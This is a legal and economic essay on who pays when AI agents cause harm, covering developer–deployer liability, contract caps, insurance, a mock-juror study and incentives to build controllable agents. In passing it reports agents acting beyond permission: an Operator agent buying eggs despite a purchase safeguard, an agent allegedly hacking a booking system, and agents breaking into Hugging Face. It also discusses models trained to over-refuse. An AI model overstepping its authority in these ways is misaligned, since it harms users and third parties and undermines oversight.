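Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 already covers accidents caused by a machine that its user is not controlling. If a car drives itself into a cyclist while its owner reads a newspaper, the owner may not have been careless. Without the Act, the cyclist would then have to prove that the car was defective. Under the Act, the car's insurer must compensate the cyclist if the car was driving itself and caused the accident, and the cyclist does not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, which may be the manufacturer. If the law did not require the car to be insured, as with some public bodies' vehicles, its owner pays instead.

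Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for the vehicle's continuing safety. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself. That person remains responsible for matters such as seat belts, and must take over when the car issues a valid request to do so. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

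Parliament could relieve drivers of responsibility because the state decides beforehand which vehicles qualify. A vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally without a person watching it, and the government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The company behind the vehicle must show that it is of good repute and has the money to meet its obligations. Nobody has made similar checks on the travel company's agent. A law that excused the travel company simply because it could not control the agent would reward it for choosing one that nobody had checked.

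The 2018 Act could also rely on an existing insurance industry with decades of claims data, because British drivers have had to insure against injuring other people since 1930. Few laws require businesses to insure against harm their software does to strangers, and insurers would have little experience to use in setting premiums.

Both of these were easier because driving is a narrow task. The authorisation can specify where a car may drive, the harm it does is mostly injury and property damage, and an examiner can compare it with a competent driver. An office agent may correct a booking in the morning and negotiate a contract in the afternoon, and the harm it could do to outsiders depends on which accounts it can reach. Regulators could more realistically authorise agents for particular jobs, such as setting drug doses or making payments below a fixed limit, where a competent person's work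 provides a standard and an insurer can estimate the worst loss.

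## How a loss is divided between deployer and developer

Suppose the supplier sues both the travel company and the developer, and wins. The court values the lost records at $1,000,000 and assigns 20% of the responsibility to the travel company and 80% to the developer. What each company pays still depends on whom the supplier may collect from, what the companies can claim from each other, and what their contract provides.

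### What the supplier can collect

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The travel company owes $200,000 and the developer $800,000, and if either cannot pay, the supplier bears that part of the loss. Under joint and several liability, each defendant owes the whole amount until the supplier has recovered it. The supplier could collect $1,000,000 from the developer, which would then have to recover $200,000 from the travel company.

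The travel company's assets of $200,000 happen to equal its share, so the supplier recovers everything under both rules. If the company had already spent $150,000 on lawyers, several liability would leave the supplier $150,000 short. The table shows that other divisions of responsibility make a much bigger difference, assuming the travel company can pay $200,000 and the developer can pay any amount.

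| Responsibility (travel company / developer) | Supplier recovers under several liability | Supplier recovers under joint and several liability | Developer's final cost under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 80% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| 50% / 50% | $700,000 | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| 99% / 1% | $210,000 | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| 100% / 0% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |

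Under joint and several liability, a developer has to cover whatever the travel company cannot pay, so a developer with 1% of the responsibility pays as much as one with 80%. Critics of the rule think this is unfair to wealthy defendants, but the shortfall would otherwise fall on a supplier that did nothing wrong.

English courts hold defendants jointly and severally liable when they have caused the same damage. In the United States, the rule varies by state. California applies it to financial losses but makes defendants only severally liable for pain and suffering. Texas generally imposes joint and several liability only on a defendant with more than half of the responsibility, so the developer would owe the supplier the full loss there and the travel company would owe $200,000. Colorado has passed a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*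 (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law divides responsibility between developers and deployers by relative fault when automated decisions lead to discrimination claims.

Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes the August 2025 verdict in *Benavides v Tesla* as the first in which an American jury held a carmaker liable for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to the driver, who had reached for a dropped phone. Compensatory damages came to about $129 million. Florida uses several liability, under which each party owes only its own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million of that amount, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

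When one party doesn't pay its full share, some states divide the shortfall among the others at fault, including the victim. Suppose the supplier kept no backups, and a jury finds it 10% responsible, the travel company 50% and the developer 40%. The travel company owes $500,000 but pays only $200,000. The supplier and the developer split the missing $300,000 in the ratio 10 to 40, so the supplier bears another $60,000 of its loss and the developer pays another $240,000. The supplier recovers $840,000 in all. A California appeal court divided a shortfall this way in *Ambriz v Kress* (1983), where a driver who had sued was partly to blame.

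### Contribution and indemnity

A defendant that has paid more than its share can claim the excess from another responsible party. Lawyers call the claim contribution when it covers part of the payment and indemnity when it covers all of it. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, judges in England and Wales must award whatever is just and equitable given each party's responsibility, up to a full indemnity.

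A full indemnity is most likely when the party that paid was not personally at fault. For example, a careful hospital whose agent doubled a patient's dose has a good case for making a careless developer repay the full amount. If the hospital had ignored warnings about the agent, a judge would probably leave it with part of the cost.

Under the 1978 Act, a defendant can claim contribution only from someone who is also liable to the victim. If the law made deployers strictly liable, like keepers of animals, but left developers liable only in negligence, a deployer could recover from a careful developer only if the developer had promised this in their contract.

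### What developers' contracts provide

The contract between the travel company and the developer can change what they owe each other, though it does not bind the supplier. Leading developers use such contracts to limit liability to roughly what the customer has paid them. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, neither side's liability can exceed "the total amount customer paid to OpenAI during the twelve months" before the event that gave rise to it. The cap does not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities or the customer's fees. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, found that the version dated 1 January 2026 keeps the twelve-month cap.

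Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit liability to "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months", and expressly apply this limit to negligence and strict product liability. They also exclude compensation for lost profits and lost data. They make no exception for gross negligence, but California law restricts such clauses and governs the contract for most customers outside Europe. In *New England Country Foods v VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot cap damages for wilful injury. Anthropic and OpenAI both provide their services "as is", though OpenAI promises that its services will substantially match their documentation.

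The caps matter most to a deployer that can pay the whole loss. Suppose a large travel company pays its developer $30,000 a year, and the supplier collects the full $1,000,000 from the travel company. If the travel company is 20% responsible, it would normally recover $800,000 from the developer. If the cap limits that claim to one year's fees, the travel company recovers $30,000 and bears the remaining $970,000.

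A court might not apply every liability cap to a claim for contribution. OpenAI's clause limits liability "under the agreement", so the travel company could argue that the cap doesn't cover its right to contribution, which comes from the general law. That argument is weaker against Anthropic, whose cap covers any damages related to its terms, including damages in tort.

Indemnity clauses can move the loss further. Both developers promise to protect business customers against claims that their services infringe intellectual property, but that promise would not cover deleted records. OpenAI's customers must in turn indemnify it against outsiders' claims related to the customers' applications or content, and the agreement covers a model's output under the heading of customer content. If a court treated the command that deleted the records as output, the developer could pay the supplier and then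 claim everything back from the travel company. The cap would not protect the company, because it does not apply to indemnities. The company's best answer would be that courts have traditionally required clear wording before making one party pay for the other's carelessness. Anthropic asks less of its customers, who must cover claims about data they supply or about use that breaks its rules.

An indemnity is worth only what the party giving it can pay. The developer would recover at most $200,000 of its $1,000,000 from the small travel company.

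Newer terms cover agents specifically. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for what its personal agents, called dots, do on their behalf. Customers must set appropriate limits, review the agents' actions and take responsibility for what the agents buy. Google's terms for the business edition of *Gemini Enterprise* make customers "solely responsible" for configuring and supervising agents and "for all actions they perform."

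Supervision of this kind does not always work. Haykel recounts that in February 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission, despite a safeguard against unapproved purchases. Under the current terms, the customer would be responsible for such a purchase and would have to report the error to the bank or payment provider.

These clauses could also affect how a court divides responsibility in the first place. The developer could point out that it told the travel company to limit and supervise its agent. The travel company could answer that a developer that expects its agents to need constant supervision knows they are unreliable.

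In English law, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets judges strike down unreasonable limits on liability in a business's standard terms. But Anthropic's terms for British customers specify Irish law and arbitration in Dublin, so the Act may not apply to a dispute.

### Whether the law should void these clauses

The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would go furthest of the three bills that would restrict such clauses. It would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable if a defective model caused harm and their own conduct was a proximate cause. It would void any promise to indemnify the developer for that liability, even one made after the harm. It would also void any term limiting claims under the bill, including claims for contribution. A developer could still promise to indemnify its customers.

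Under the institute's bill, a court dividing responsibility would consider what each defendant knew about the model's behaviour and how close that defendant's actions were to the harm. In the travel case these factors conflict, because the developer knew more about the model, while the travel company gave the instruction that led to the deletion.

Businesses have good reasons to divide risk themselves. Nguyen and colleagues note that developers and deployers are often both corporations, which can negotiate before an accident or settle afterwards. A developer cannot see what every customer's agent can access, while the customer can estimate its own exposure and insure against it. Some customers may prefer cheap access with little protection. Anthropic's terms call its limits on liability "an essential basis of the bargain", and a developer that had to give up its limits would probably charge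 more.

That argument depends on the customer being able to bargain. The small travel company accepts standard terms by clicking a button, and may find similar terms everywhere. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate from the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold (2023) warned that a few powerful developers could shift blame to smaller companies that can neither prevent the harm nor pay for it. Arnold recommended joint and several liability and limiting the indemnities that protect the wealthiest developers. Developers could still indemnify their users.

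The supplier is not a party to the contract between deployer and developer either, but joint and several liability protects the supplier without voiding any contract. Voiding the clauses mainly protects deployers. That protection is easier to justify for standard terms that small businesses must accept than for contracts negotiated by large companies with lawyers and insurers, but the institute's bill treats both alike.

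### Insurance

If the travel company had insurance that covered the supplier's claim, the supplier could recover far more than $200,000. But many policies neither include nor exclude AI. Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* explains that insurers call this "silent AI" and have not priced it. According to an industry report it cites, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI was in silent cover. In a 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI.

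An ordinary American general liability policy would probably not pay for the deleted records. The standard wording covers damage to tangible property, which it defines to exclude electronic data. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to add generative AI exclusions drafted by Verisk, which writes much of the industry's standard wording. Cyber policies and policies for professional mistakes are more likely to pay, because insurers design them for lost data and financial losses.

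Anat Lior, who compared AI agents to employees and advises an insurer, told Douglas that existing policies of this sort already cover much of the use of AI. Because AI has so many uses, she doubted that insurers would start by excluding it, as they did with cyber risks. She expects them to rewrite silent cover only after a very large loss. Verisk's wording, however, suggests that some insurers want at least the option of excluding AI.

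Insurers would find the risk difficult to price. On the invented figures from earlier, an insurer would need $1,000 a year to cover expected claims against a travel company that limits its agent's access, and $5,000 for one that does not. Real insurers lack such figures, and they cannot assume losses will be spread evenly over time. Car accidents mostly happen independently, but one faulty update could make thousands of customers' agents delete records in the same week.

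Haykel discusses no-fault compensation schemes as an alternative that would pay victims quickly, without anyone having to decide who was to blame. The supplier's compensation would no longer depend on how a court divided the blame or on the travel company's insurance. A legislature would still have to decide how much developers and deployers each paid into the scheme.

### How mock jurors divided the blame

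In an American jury trial, the jury usually decides the percentages these sums depend on, and it cannot assign any responsibility to the AI. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published an experiment on what people do with the blame they would otherwise have given the AI.

They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each participant judged two of four invented cases:

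- A fan cloned an influencer's voice, and a scammer used a recording to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped. He paid $100,000.
- A man with kidney problems followed an AI-generated weight-loss plan that a friend had given him.
- An editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, and the text leaked.
- An AI system deleted business data from a shared server whose manager had ignored advice to make backups.

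Each case had a victim, a user of the AI, and a company that had both developed and deployed the AI. The study calls this company the deployer, but it corresponds to the developer in the travel case. The user corresponds most closely to the travel company.

Participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three. Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) initially blamed the AI in at least one. Participants blamed the AI in 37% of answers about the deleted data and 40% about the manuscript, but in 16% about the fake kidnapping and 10% about the weight-loss plan. One participant put 65% of the fault for the deletion on the AI because it had not checked with anyone first.

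Three participants gave identical first answers about the manuscript but reassigned the AI's 15% in different ways:

| | Victim | Company that made the AI | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Company absorbs the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| All shares grow in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Company's share falls | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

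The researchers call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame moves to the victim or the user. Compared with a case in which the company absorbs that whole share, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). Blame moved to only the user in 31 answers, only the victim in 23, and both in 17, so victims took on some of the AI's share in 40 of the 97.

That measure also counts participants who scaled up everyone's share proportionally. Leakage measured against proportional scaling occurred in 26 of 95 answers (27%) and reached victims in 13. This lower figure is better evidence that people actively shift blame towards victims and users, but the earlier, higher figure matters more for compensation, because a victim whose share rises from 10% to 12% loses money whatever the reason.

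In the travel case, suppose a jury would have put 40% of the fault on the agent, 40% on the developer and 20% on the travel company. If the developer absorbs the agent's share, the result is the 80/20 division, and the supplier recovers everything. If the jurors instead scale up the developer's and the travel company's shares in proportion, the travel company bears one third. Under several liability it would owe about $333,000 but pay only $200,000, leaving the supplier about $133,000 short.

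Nguyen and colleagues point out that employers' liability would assign the agent's share of fault to its employer, as the law does with an employee's share. In *Spencer v Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania court added an employee's 19% to the employer's 45%. The total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. For an AI agent, a court would first have to decide whether the developer or the deployer was the employer. That question doesn't arise in the experiment, because the developer and the deployer are the same company.

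The last stage tested "liability cliffs", points at which a small change in a party's share of the fault greatly changes what that party pays or receives. In a few states, a victim with any fault recovers nothing, while in others this happens only once the victim's share reaches 50%. Joint and several liability creates similar cliffs for defendants, either at any fault above zero or at a threshold such as 51%. The researchers taught two thirds of the participants one of these four rules and taught the rest rules without cliffs. Everyone then divided the fault again while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

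Under rules with a cliff, only 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold, nine of them in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, 3 of 131 answers crossed the same thresholds. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself, but combined they raised the proportion of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

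No participant who moved a share across a payout threshold mentioned the money. One raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51% by assuming that the company had assured the user that the manuscript would be safe, though the case description mentioned no such assurance. Another cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% and repeated the previous explanation almost word for word.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without much risk that jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay. Nevada and Oregon already allow joint and several liability as an exception for some environmental harms. It would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but it would not restore compensation lost because blame shifted to the victim.

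The experiment can measure how much fault people assign to the AI, which real verdicts don't record because a verdict form has no line for it. Random assignment also makes the comparison between rules fair. But no control group answered the second question without learning that the AI could not bear fault, so some of the shift in answers may be ordinary changes of mind. Few participants were near some of the thresholds where liability changes sharply, so few had much reason to cross them. Only 23% of answers were in the range the researchers had chosen for testing the rule that any fault bars a victim's claim.

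Real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers for days and have to agree with each other, while these participants read one paragraph and decided alone. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree, and the researchers reminded them of their earlier answers, which may have encouraged consistency. Evidence from actual trials suggests that jurors respond more strongly to cliffs than these participants did. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Best and Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to put more than half of the fault on a victim in states where that would end the claim. Other differences between the states could explain that result. Both studies are of limited use for England and Wales, where judges decide almost all negligence claims and give reasons for the shares they set.

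## What each rule does to the developer's incentive to build controllable agents

A developer that expects to pay for the damage when its agents delete records has an incentive to train them not to. If somebody else will pay, its incentive depends on whether customers will spend more on an agent that behaves better. Economists use a simple model of accidents to compare how legal rules affect this incentive.

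### The standard model

Let x be what the developer spends each year on controllability, meaning how far people can predict, limit, correct and stop an agent. Let y be what the deployer spends on supervising it. An accident costs H, and its probability p(x, y) falls as either company spends more. The best result for everyone taken together, victims included, is the one that minimises

x + y + p(x, y)H

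Each company should keep spending on precautions until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. Preventing every accident would usually cost more than the accidents do.

The law affects spending by deciding who pays H. A developer that expects to pay 80% of each loss stops spending on prevention once another dollar would prevent less than $1.25 of harm, because it would save less than $1 itself. A deployer that expects to pay 20% stops once another dollar would prevent less than $5. Splitting losses in a way that looks fair after an accident can therefore lead both companies to spend too little on preventing one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a party with no liability will under-invest. Its example is a human supervisor who is liable for approving an agent's last step, while whoever designed the component that caused the error is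 not.

Guido Calabresi called the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider". Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed that courts hold liable whichever party is best placed to judge which precautions are worth taking and to act on that judgment. Courts would then no longer have to judge the precautions themselves, as Judge Hand's formula requires. The best-placed party is usually the developer when an accident results from an agent's tendency to delete things, and it is the deployer when the accident results from the agent's access to a supplier's accounts.

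People can also reduce accidents by doing less of a risky activity. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) showed that negligence gives them too little reason to do so, because a careful person pays nothing for the harm that remains. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier. The detour puts more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury call it careless. Under strict liability, the driver would have to weigh the view against the extra risk.

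Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that American courts should stop limiting strict liability for dangerous activities to uncommon ones. By his reasoning, even if AI agents became common in ordinary offices, that would not be a reason to reject strict liability for them.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 deployers each run an agent with a 2% chance a year of causing a $1 million loss. The developer can cut that chance to 0.5% by spending $5 million a year. Each deployer can also pay $4,000 a year for supervision, which removes a quarter of whatever risk remains.

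| Precautions | Yearly cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Supervision by deployers | $4 million | $15 million | $19 million |
| Spending by the developer | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| Both | $9 million | $3.75 million | $12.75 million |

The cheapest arrangement is for the developer to spend the $5 million and for the deployers not to supervise. Once the agent is controllable, supervision costs each deployer $4,000 and prevents only $1,250 of expected harm.

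Now suppose the law makes only the deployers liable, whether or not they were careless, and each can pay $1 million. A deployer with the ordinary agent would expect to lose $19,000 a year, with $4,000 going to supervision and $15,000 to damages. With the controllable agent it would expect to lose $5,000, so it would pay up to $14,000 more for that agent. The developer needs only $5,000 more from each customer to cover its costs, so it builds the controllable agent even though no victim can sue it.

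If each deployer has only $200,000, like the travel company, the developer does not build the controllable agent. Such a company can lose at most $200,000, so it expects to pay $4,000 a year in damages with the ordinary agent and $1,000 with the controllable one. It would pay only $3,000 more for the controllable agent, less than the $5,000 the developer needs. It would not supervise the ordinary agent either, because supervision would save it only $1,000. Victims lose $20 million a year and recover at most $4 million. In this example, a deployer would pay an extra $5,000 for the controllable agent only if it had assets of at least about $333,000.

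Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, proved that a company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause takes too little care and engages in too much risky activity. A company with $30,000, for example, treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. It also has less reason to insure, because 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses its victims would otherwise bear.

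Wealthy deployers must also be able to tell the two agents apart. If they wrongly believe that the ordinary agent has a 0.6% chance of causing a loss, they will pay only $1,000 more for the controllable one. Obidzinski and Oytana (2022) found that when operators overrate an AI system, making them strictly liable lets its manufacturer under-invest in quality. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) later modeled AI that advises people, taking into account automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. They found that shifting some liability to the manufacturer can lead it to choose a better level of accuracy and may also lead users to think harder about the advice.

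### Comparing the rules

The table applies each rule to the same 1,000 deployers. It assumes that wealthy deployers know the risks, that the developer can pay for everything, and that the rule covers the loss.

| Who is liable | Does the developer invest if deployers can pay in full? | Does it invest if each deployer has $200,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers alone, without proof of their own fault (as keepers, as employers, or under a non-delegable duty) | Yes. Each would pay up to $14,000 more | No. Each would pay only $3,000 more |
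| Deployers alone, in negligence | No. Each would pay at most $4,000 more | No |
| The developer, in negligence | Yes, if victims can prove what it should have done | Yes, on the same condition |
| The developer, strictly, alone or together with deployers | Yes | Yes |

The keeper rule has weaknesses that the table leaves out. The English Act's knowledge requirement, if copied for agents, would reward deployers that avoided reading about incidents. Under the American rule, no developer would gain by fixing a fault that all the leading agents shared. These problems would matter less if the law treated the developer of a hosted model as a second keeper. The developer would then bear $800,000 of every loss, even if it could recover $200,000 from the deployer each time. Preventing 15 losses a year would save it $12 million, so it would have reason to spend $5 million to prevent them.

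Respondeat superior has the same effect as the keeper rule if only the deployer counts as the employer, and the same effect as joint liability if the developer does too. But employers are not liable for frolics, in which an employee pursues its own ends instead of the employer's. If deployers were liable only as employers, they would not be liable when an agent caused harm by pursuing a hidden aim. The developer would therefore gain little by preventing hidden aims, even though they could do the most damage.

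Non-delegable duties give the developer a better incentive than the table suggests, because those who owe them are often hospitals and schools. A hospital can usually pay for its patients' injuries, buys in bulk, and can make test results a condition of its contract, so it resembles the wealthy, informed deployer in the example. The duty has no effect on agents that harm people outside anyone's care.

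Holding deployers liable only for negligence gives the developer too little incentive to build the controllable agent. Supervising the ordinary agent costs $4,000 and prevents $5,000 of harm, so reasonable care requires it. A deployer that supervises owes nothing for the 15 accidents that still happen. Buying the controllable agent would save it only the $4,000 it spends on supervision, which is less than the developer's $5,000 cost. Outsiders therefore still lose $15 million a year, which the developer could have reduced to $5 million.

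A negligence claim against the developer gives it a much stronger incentive to build controllable agents. Reasonable care requires spending $5 million to prevent $15 million in losses, so a developer that expects courts to agree will spend the money. Most claims for defective design have the same effect.

Negligence and strict liability give the developer different incentives when nobody outside the company knows that a precaution exists. Suppose one of its engineers sees a way to prevent two more accidents a year for $500,000. Under strict liability, the developer saves $2 million by trying it. Under negligence, it probably saves nothing, because no victim could show that a reasonable developer would have taken the same precaution.

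*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) uses this difference to propose "manufacturer residual liability". Operators and victims pay for accidents caused by their own carelessness, and the manufacturer pays for all the others, whether or not the product was defective. This gives operators a reason to take care and manufacturers a reason to do research. A manufacturer can pass its expected liability on to operators by charging for use, so a business that runs its agent all day pays more than one that runs it once a week. In the worked example, the controllable agent still causes $5,000 of expected harm per deployer. If the price includes that cost, a business that gains only $2,000 from the agent will stop using it.

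Guerra and colleagues think prices pass incentives from manufacturers to operators much more easily than from operators to manufacturers. The wealthy deployers in the example do give the developer an incentive, but only because they know how risky each agent is. Customers can seldom measure a developer's safety work, though the developer can measure how much they use its agents.

The rule from Guerra and colleagues has a gap when operators are poor, because the manufacturer pays nothing if the operator was careless. Deployers with $200,000 gain nothing by supervising the ordinary agent, since supervision costs them as much as the damages they would otherwise expect to pay. If they did not supervise it, the developer would escape liability and victims could claim only against companies unable to pay in full. A court could close the gap by also holding the developer liable for whatever a careless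 deployer cannot pay. Guerra and colleagues also exclude robots that act with no human involvement, although their model covers an operator who only watches for warnings.

A liability rule cannot by itself correct the effects of weak competition on a developer's incentives. Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, model a monopoly whose robots sometimes drive themselves and sometimes need a human driver. Both strict liability and negligence lead the manufacturer to maintain its robots properly and users to drive carefully, if courts can observe what each did. But the monopoly may spend too much or too little on research under any combination of these rules, because its pricing also determines how many robots it sells. A few large companies develop the leading AI models, so the real market lies somewhere between this monopoly and a competitive market.

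*Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue, 2026) proposes a federal scheme, modelled on workers' compensation, in which manufacturers and deployers would pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI. The scheme would not cover financial AI, because an investment adviser cannot insure its clients against a falling market. The travel company's supplier also suffered a financial loss, but no market crash caused it and the developer could have made it less likely, so Logue's reason for the exclusion does not apply.

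### How excusing companies without control rewards poor control

If the law excused every company that could not control its agent, it would penalise developers for the spending that reduces harm most. A developer that made its agent controllable would spend $5 million and might then have to pay for the remaining $5 million of harm, whereas it would pay nothing if it left the agent as it was. Making a company pay for an agent it could not control may still seem unfair.

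Customers would reinforce that choice. A wealthy deployer liable only for agents it can control would expect to pay $5,000 a year in damages with the controllable agent and nothing with the uncontrollable one, so it would pay a higher price for the second. Approval steps, off switches and detailed records would become legal risks, and a developer could sell their absence as an advantage.

Parts of existing law already give companies a reason to keep less control over their agents. A deployer that directs its agent closely looks more like an employer, as the nightclub did in *Hawley*, and a developer may avoid a keeper's liability by publishing its model for download. Ramakrishnan points out that publishing a model's weights also makes it harder for a victim to prove which model a hacker used, because the developer has no record of its use. Companies have a similar reason to keep poor logs.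 Yao would hold gaps in the logs against whichever company controlled the logs, but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when the evidence is truly unavailable.

Negligence law addresses part of the problem, though legal scholars disagree about how much. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that negligence does not cover harm from behaviour that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because no reasonable precaution existed. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. In *Bolton v Stone*, Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. In *Lance v Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer that released a model after admitting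 it could not prevent dangerous behaviour would risk punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim.

His reply is convincing for a model that should never have been released. It is less helpful for a booking agent whose benefits exceed its risks, because releasing that agent is reasonable and the people it harms still recover nothing. Strict liability would hold the developer liable in both cases.

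*Product liability for defective AI* (Buiten, 2024) suggests that the legal standard for a defect should reflect how much control the producer and the user each have over a risk, and how aware of it they are. That makes sense if a court considers the control each company could have had at a reasonable cost. If it considers only the control each company actually had, a developer can reduce its liability by leaving out the off switch. It is safer to base liability on the decision to release or deploy an agent. The travel company, for example, could not retrain its agent, but it could have left the job to an employee.

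Companies also need the incentive before the agent starts work. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as rewards, monitoring and enforcement, will work on AI agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. A court can make the developer pay, even though a travel company using the agent cannot threaten it with dismissal.

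### Evidence from other industries

The model assumes that companies respond to the prospect of paying damages. No one can yet test that properly for AI agents, because courts have decided few cases. Experience elsewhere suggests that liability changes behaviour, though not always by making products safer.

American anaesthetists are a favourable example of how liability affects safety. In the 1980s, when malpractice insurance had become very expensive, their professional society studied past claims. Many patients had died or suffered brain damage because nobody noticed in time that they were not getting enough oxygen. The society adopted monitoring standards, and deaths and insurance premiums fell. Monitoring equipment was improving anyway, so liability probably explains only part of the improvement.

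Studies of drivers support the same conclusion. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared American states between 1970 and 1998 and found that laws reducing drivers' liability for accidents led to more traffic deaths. But AI developers make decisions very differently from individual drivers, who have their own habits.

Lawsuits can also reveal dangers that companies have kept quiet. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which found that private lawsuits had helped start car recalls. He also cites research suggesting that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it pays. If so, negligence claims have an advantage over strict liability, because victims must investigate how the company behaved to prove negligence. People who blame ChatGPT for a relative's suicide have alleged that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week. OpenAI says it tested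 the model thoroughly.

Liability can discourage companies from supplying products such as vaccines and medical implants. Ramakrishnan thinks it has probably driven useful vaccines off the market, and quotes Nora Freeman Engstrom's finding that research flourished after Congress shielded manufacturers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied a sudden rise in lawsuits against American companies that supplied plastics for medical implants. They found that implant innovation fell sharply, even though the lawsuits mainly threatened the suppliers, not the implant makers. A small deployer could suffer similarly if the developer withdrew or restricted the model it uses.

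The implant suppliers could avoid a large liability by giving up a small part of their business, but agents are central to what AI developers sell. A developer therefore has more reason to fix an agent than to leave the market, provided it knows how. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law could push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. He thought they were unlikely to be held strictly liable under current law if judges saw AI as socially useful.

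Axios also describes an Australian man whose agent allegedly hacked a booking system and removed someone else from a full fitness class to make room for him. Few people would sue over losing a place in a class. Liability does little to prevent harms too small to be worth a lawsuit, even if agents cause thousands of them.

### The risk that developers stop looking

Ramakrishnan's most serious objection to relying on liability is that it can discourage developers from investigating their own models. A test that reveals a danger helps a victim prove that the model caused the harm. It also shows that the developer knew about the danger, which may expose the developer to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same incentive not to investigate. The problem is worse for AI because developers have most of the expertise, so outsiders depend on them to learn about the risks.

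In the worked example, negligence tempts the developer not to look for precautions. If it discovers that $5 million would prevent 15 accidents a year, it must spend the money or risk paying for those accidents. If it never looks, victims may be unable to prove that the precaution existed. Under strict liability, the developer pays for whichever of the 20 accidents occur, whether or not it looked, so it gains by finding out how to prevent them.

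Ramakrishnan accepts that strict liability would help in some respects but thinks it would do harm in others. A strictly liable developer has even more to lose from evidence that its model caused a particular harm, since the victim needs little else to win. The developer could publish the model's weights so that victims could not trace harm to the model. Under negligence, publishing the weights might itself count as careless because it is the riskier form of release.

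That objection is stronger when the harm is hard to trace. If a stranger uses a downloaded model in a cyberattack, the victim may never learn which model it was. But the travel company knows which agent deleted the supplier's records, and the developer hosting the model has a record of the session. Hiding causation would be difficult in that case, so the incentive to look for cheap precautions should matter more.

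OpenAI publicly admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which suggests that developers do not always follow their narrow financial interest. However, nobody knows how many incidents other companies have kept quiet.

A legislature could make it more expensive for a developer to stay silent about an incident than to disclose it. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer harms someone, if it did not discover and disclose the incident or did not employ independent experts to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, he would consider making directors and senior managers pay personally if the company had hired no such experts. Another option is to penalise a developer for omitting a precaution that a comparable rival was using. He doubts that any of these measures would fully remove the incentive to avoid bad news.

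### Useful agents that never reach the market

Strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its agents cause, even though it receives only part of the benefit they produce. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it may train the model to refuse far too often, leaving people without information they need. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unjustified.

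Shavell replies that governments should subsidise activities that benefit outsiders and still make those responsible pay for the harm they cause. Ramakrishnan responds that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about whether to answer questions on medicine doses, because refusing would still reduce its liability. Only a subsidy for that kind of answer would help, and no government is likely to run a separate subsidy for each of thousands of kinds of answer.

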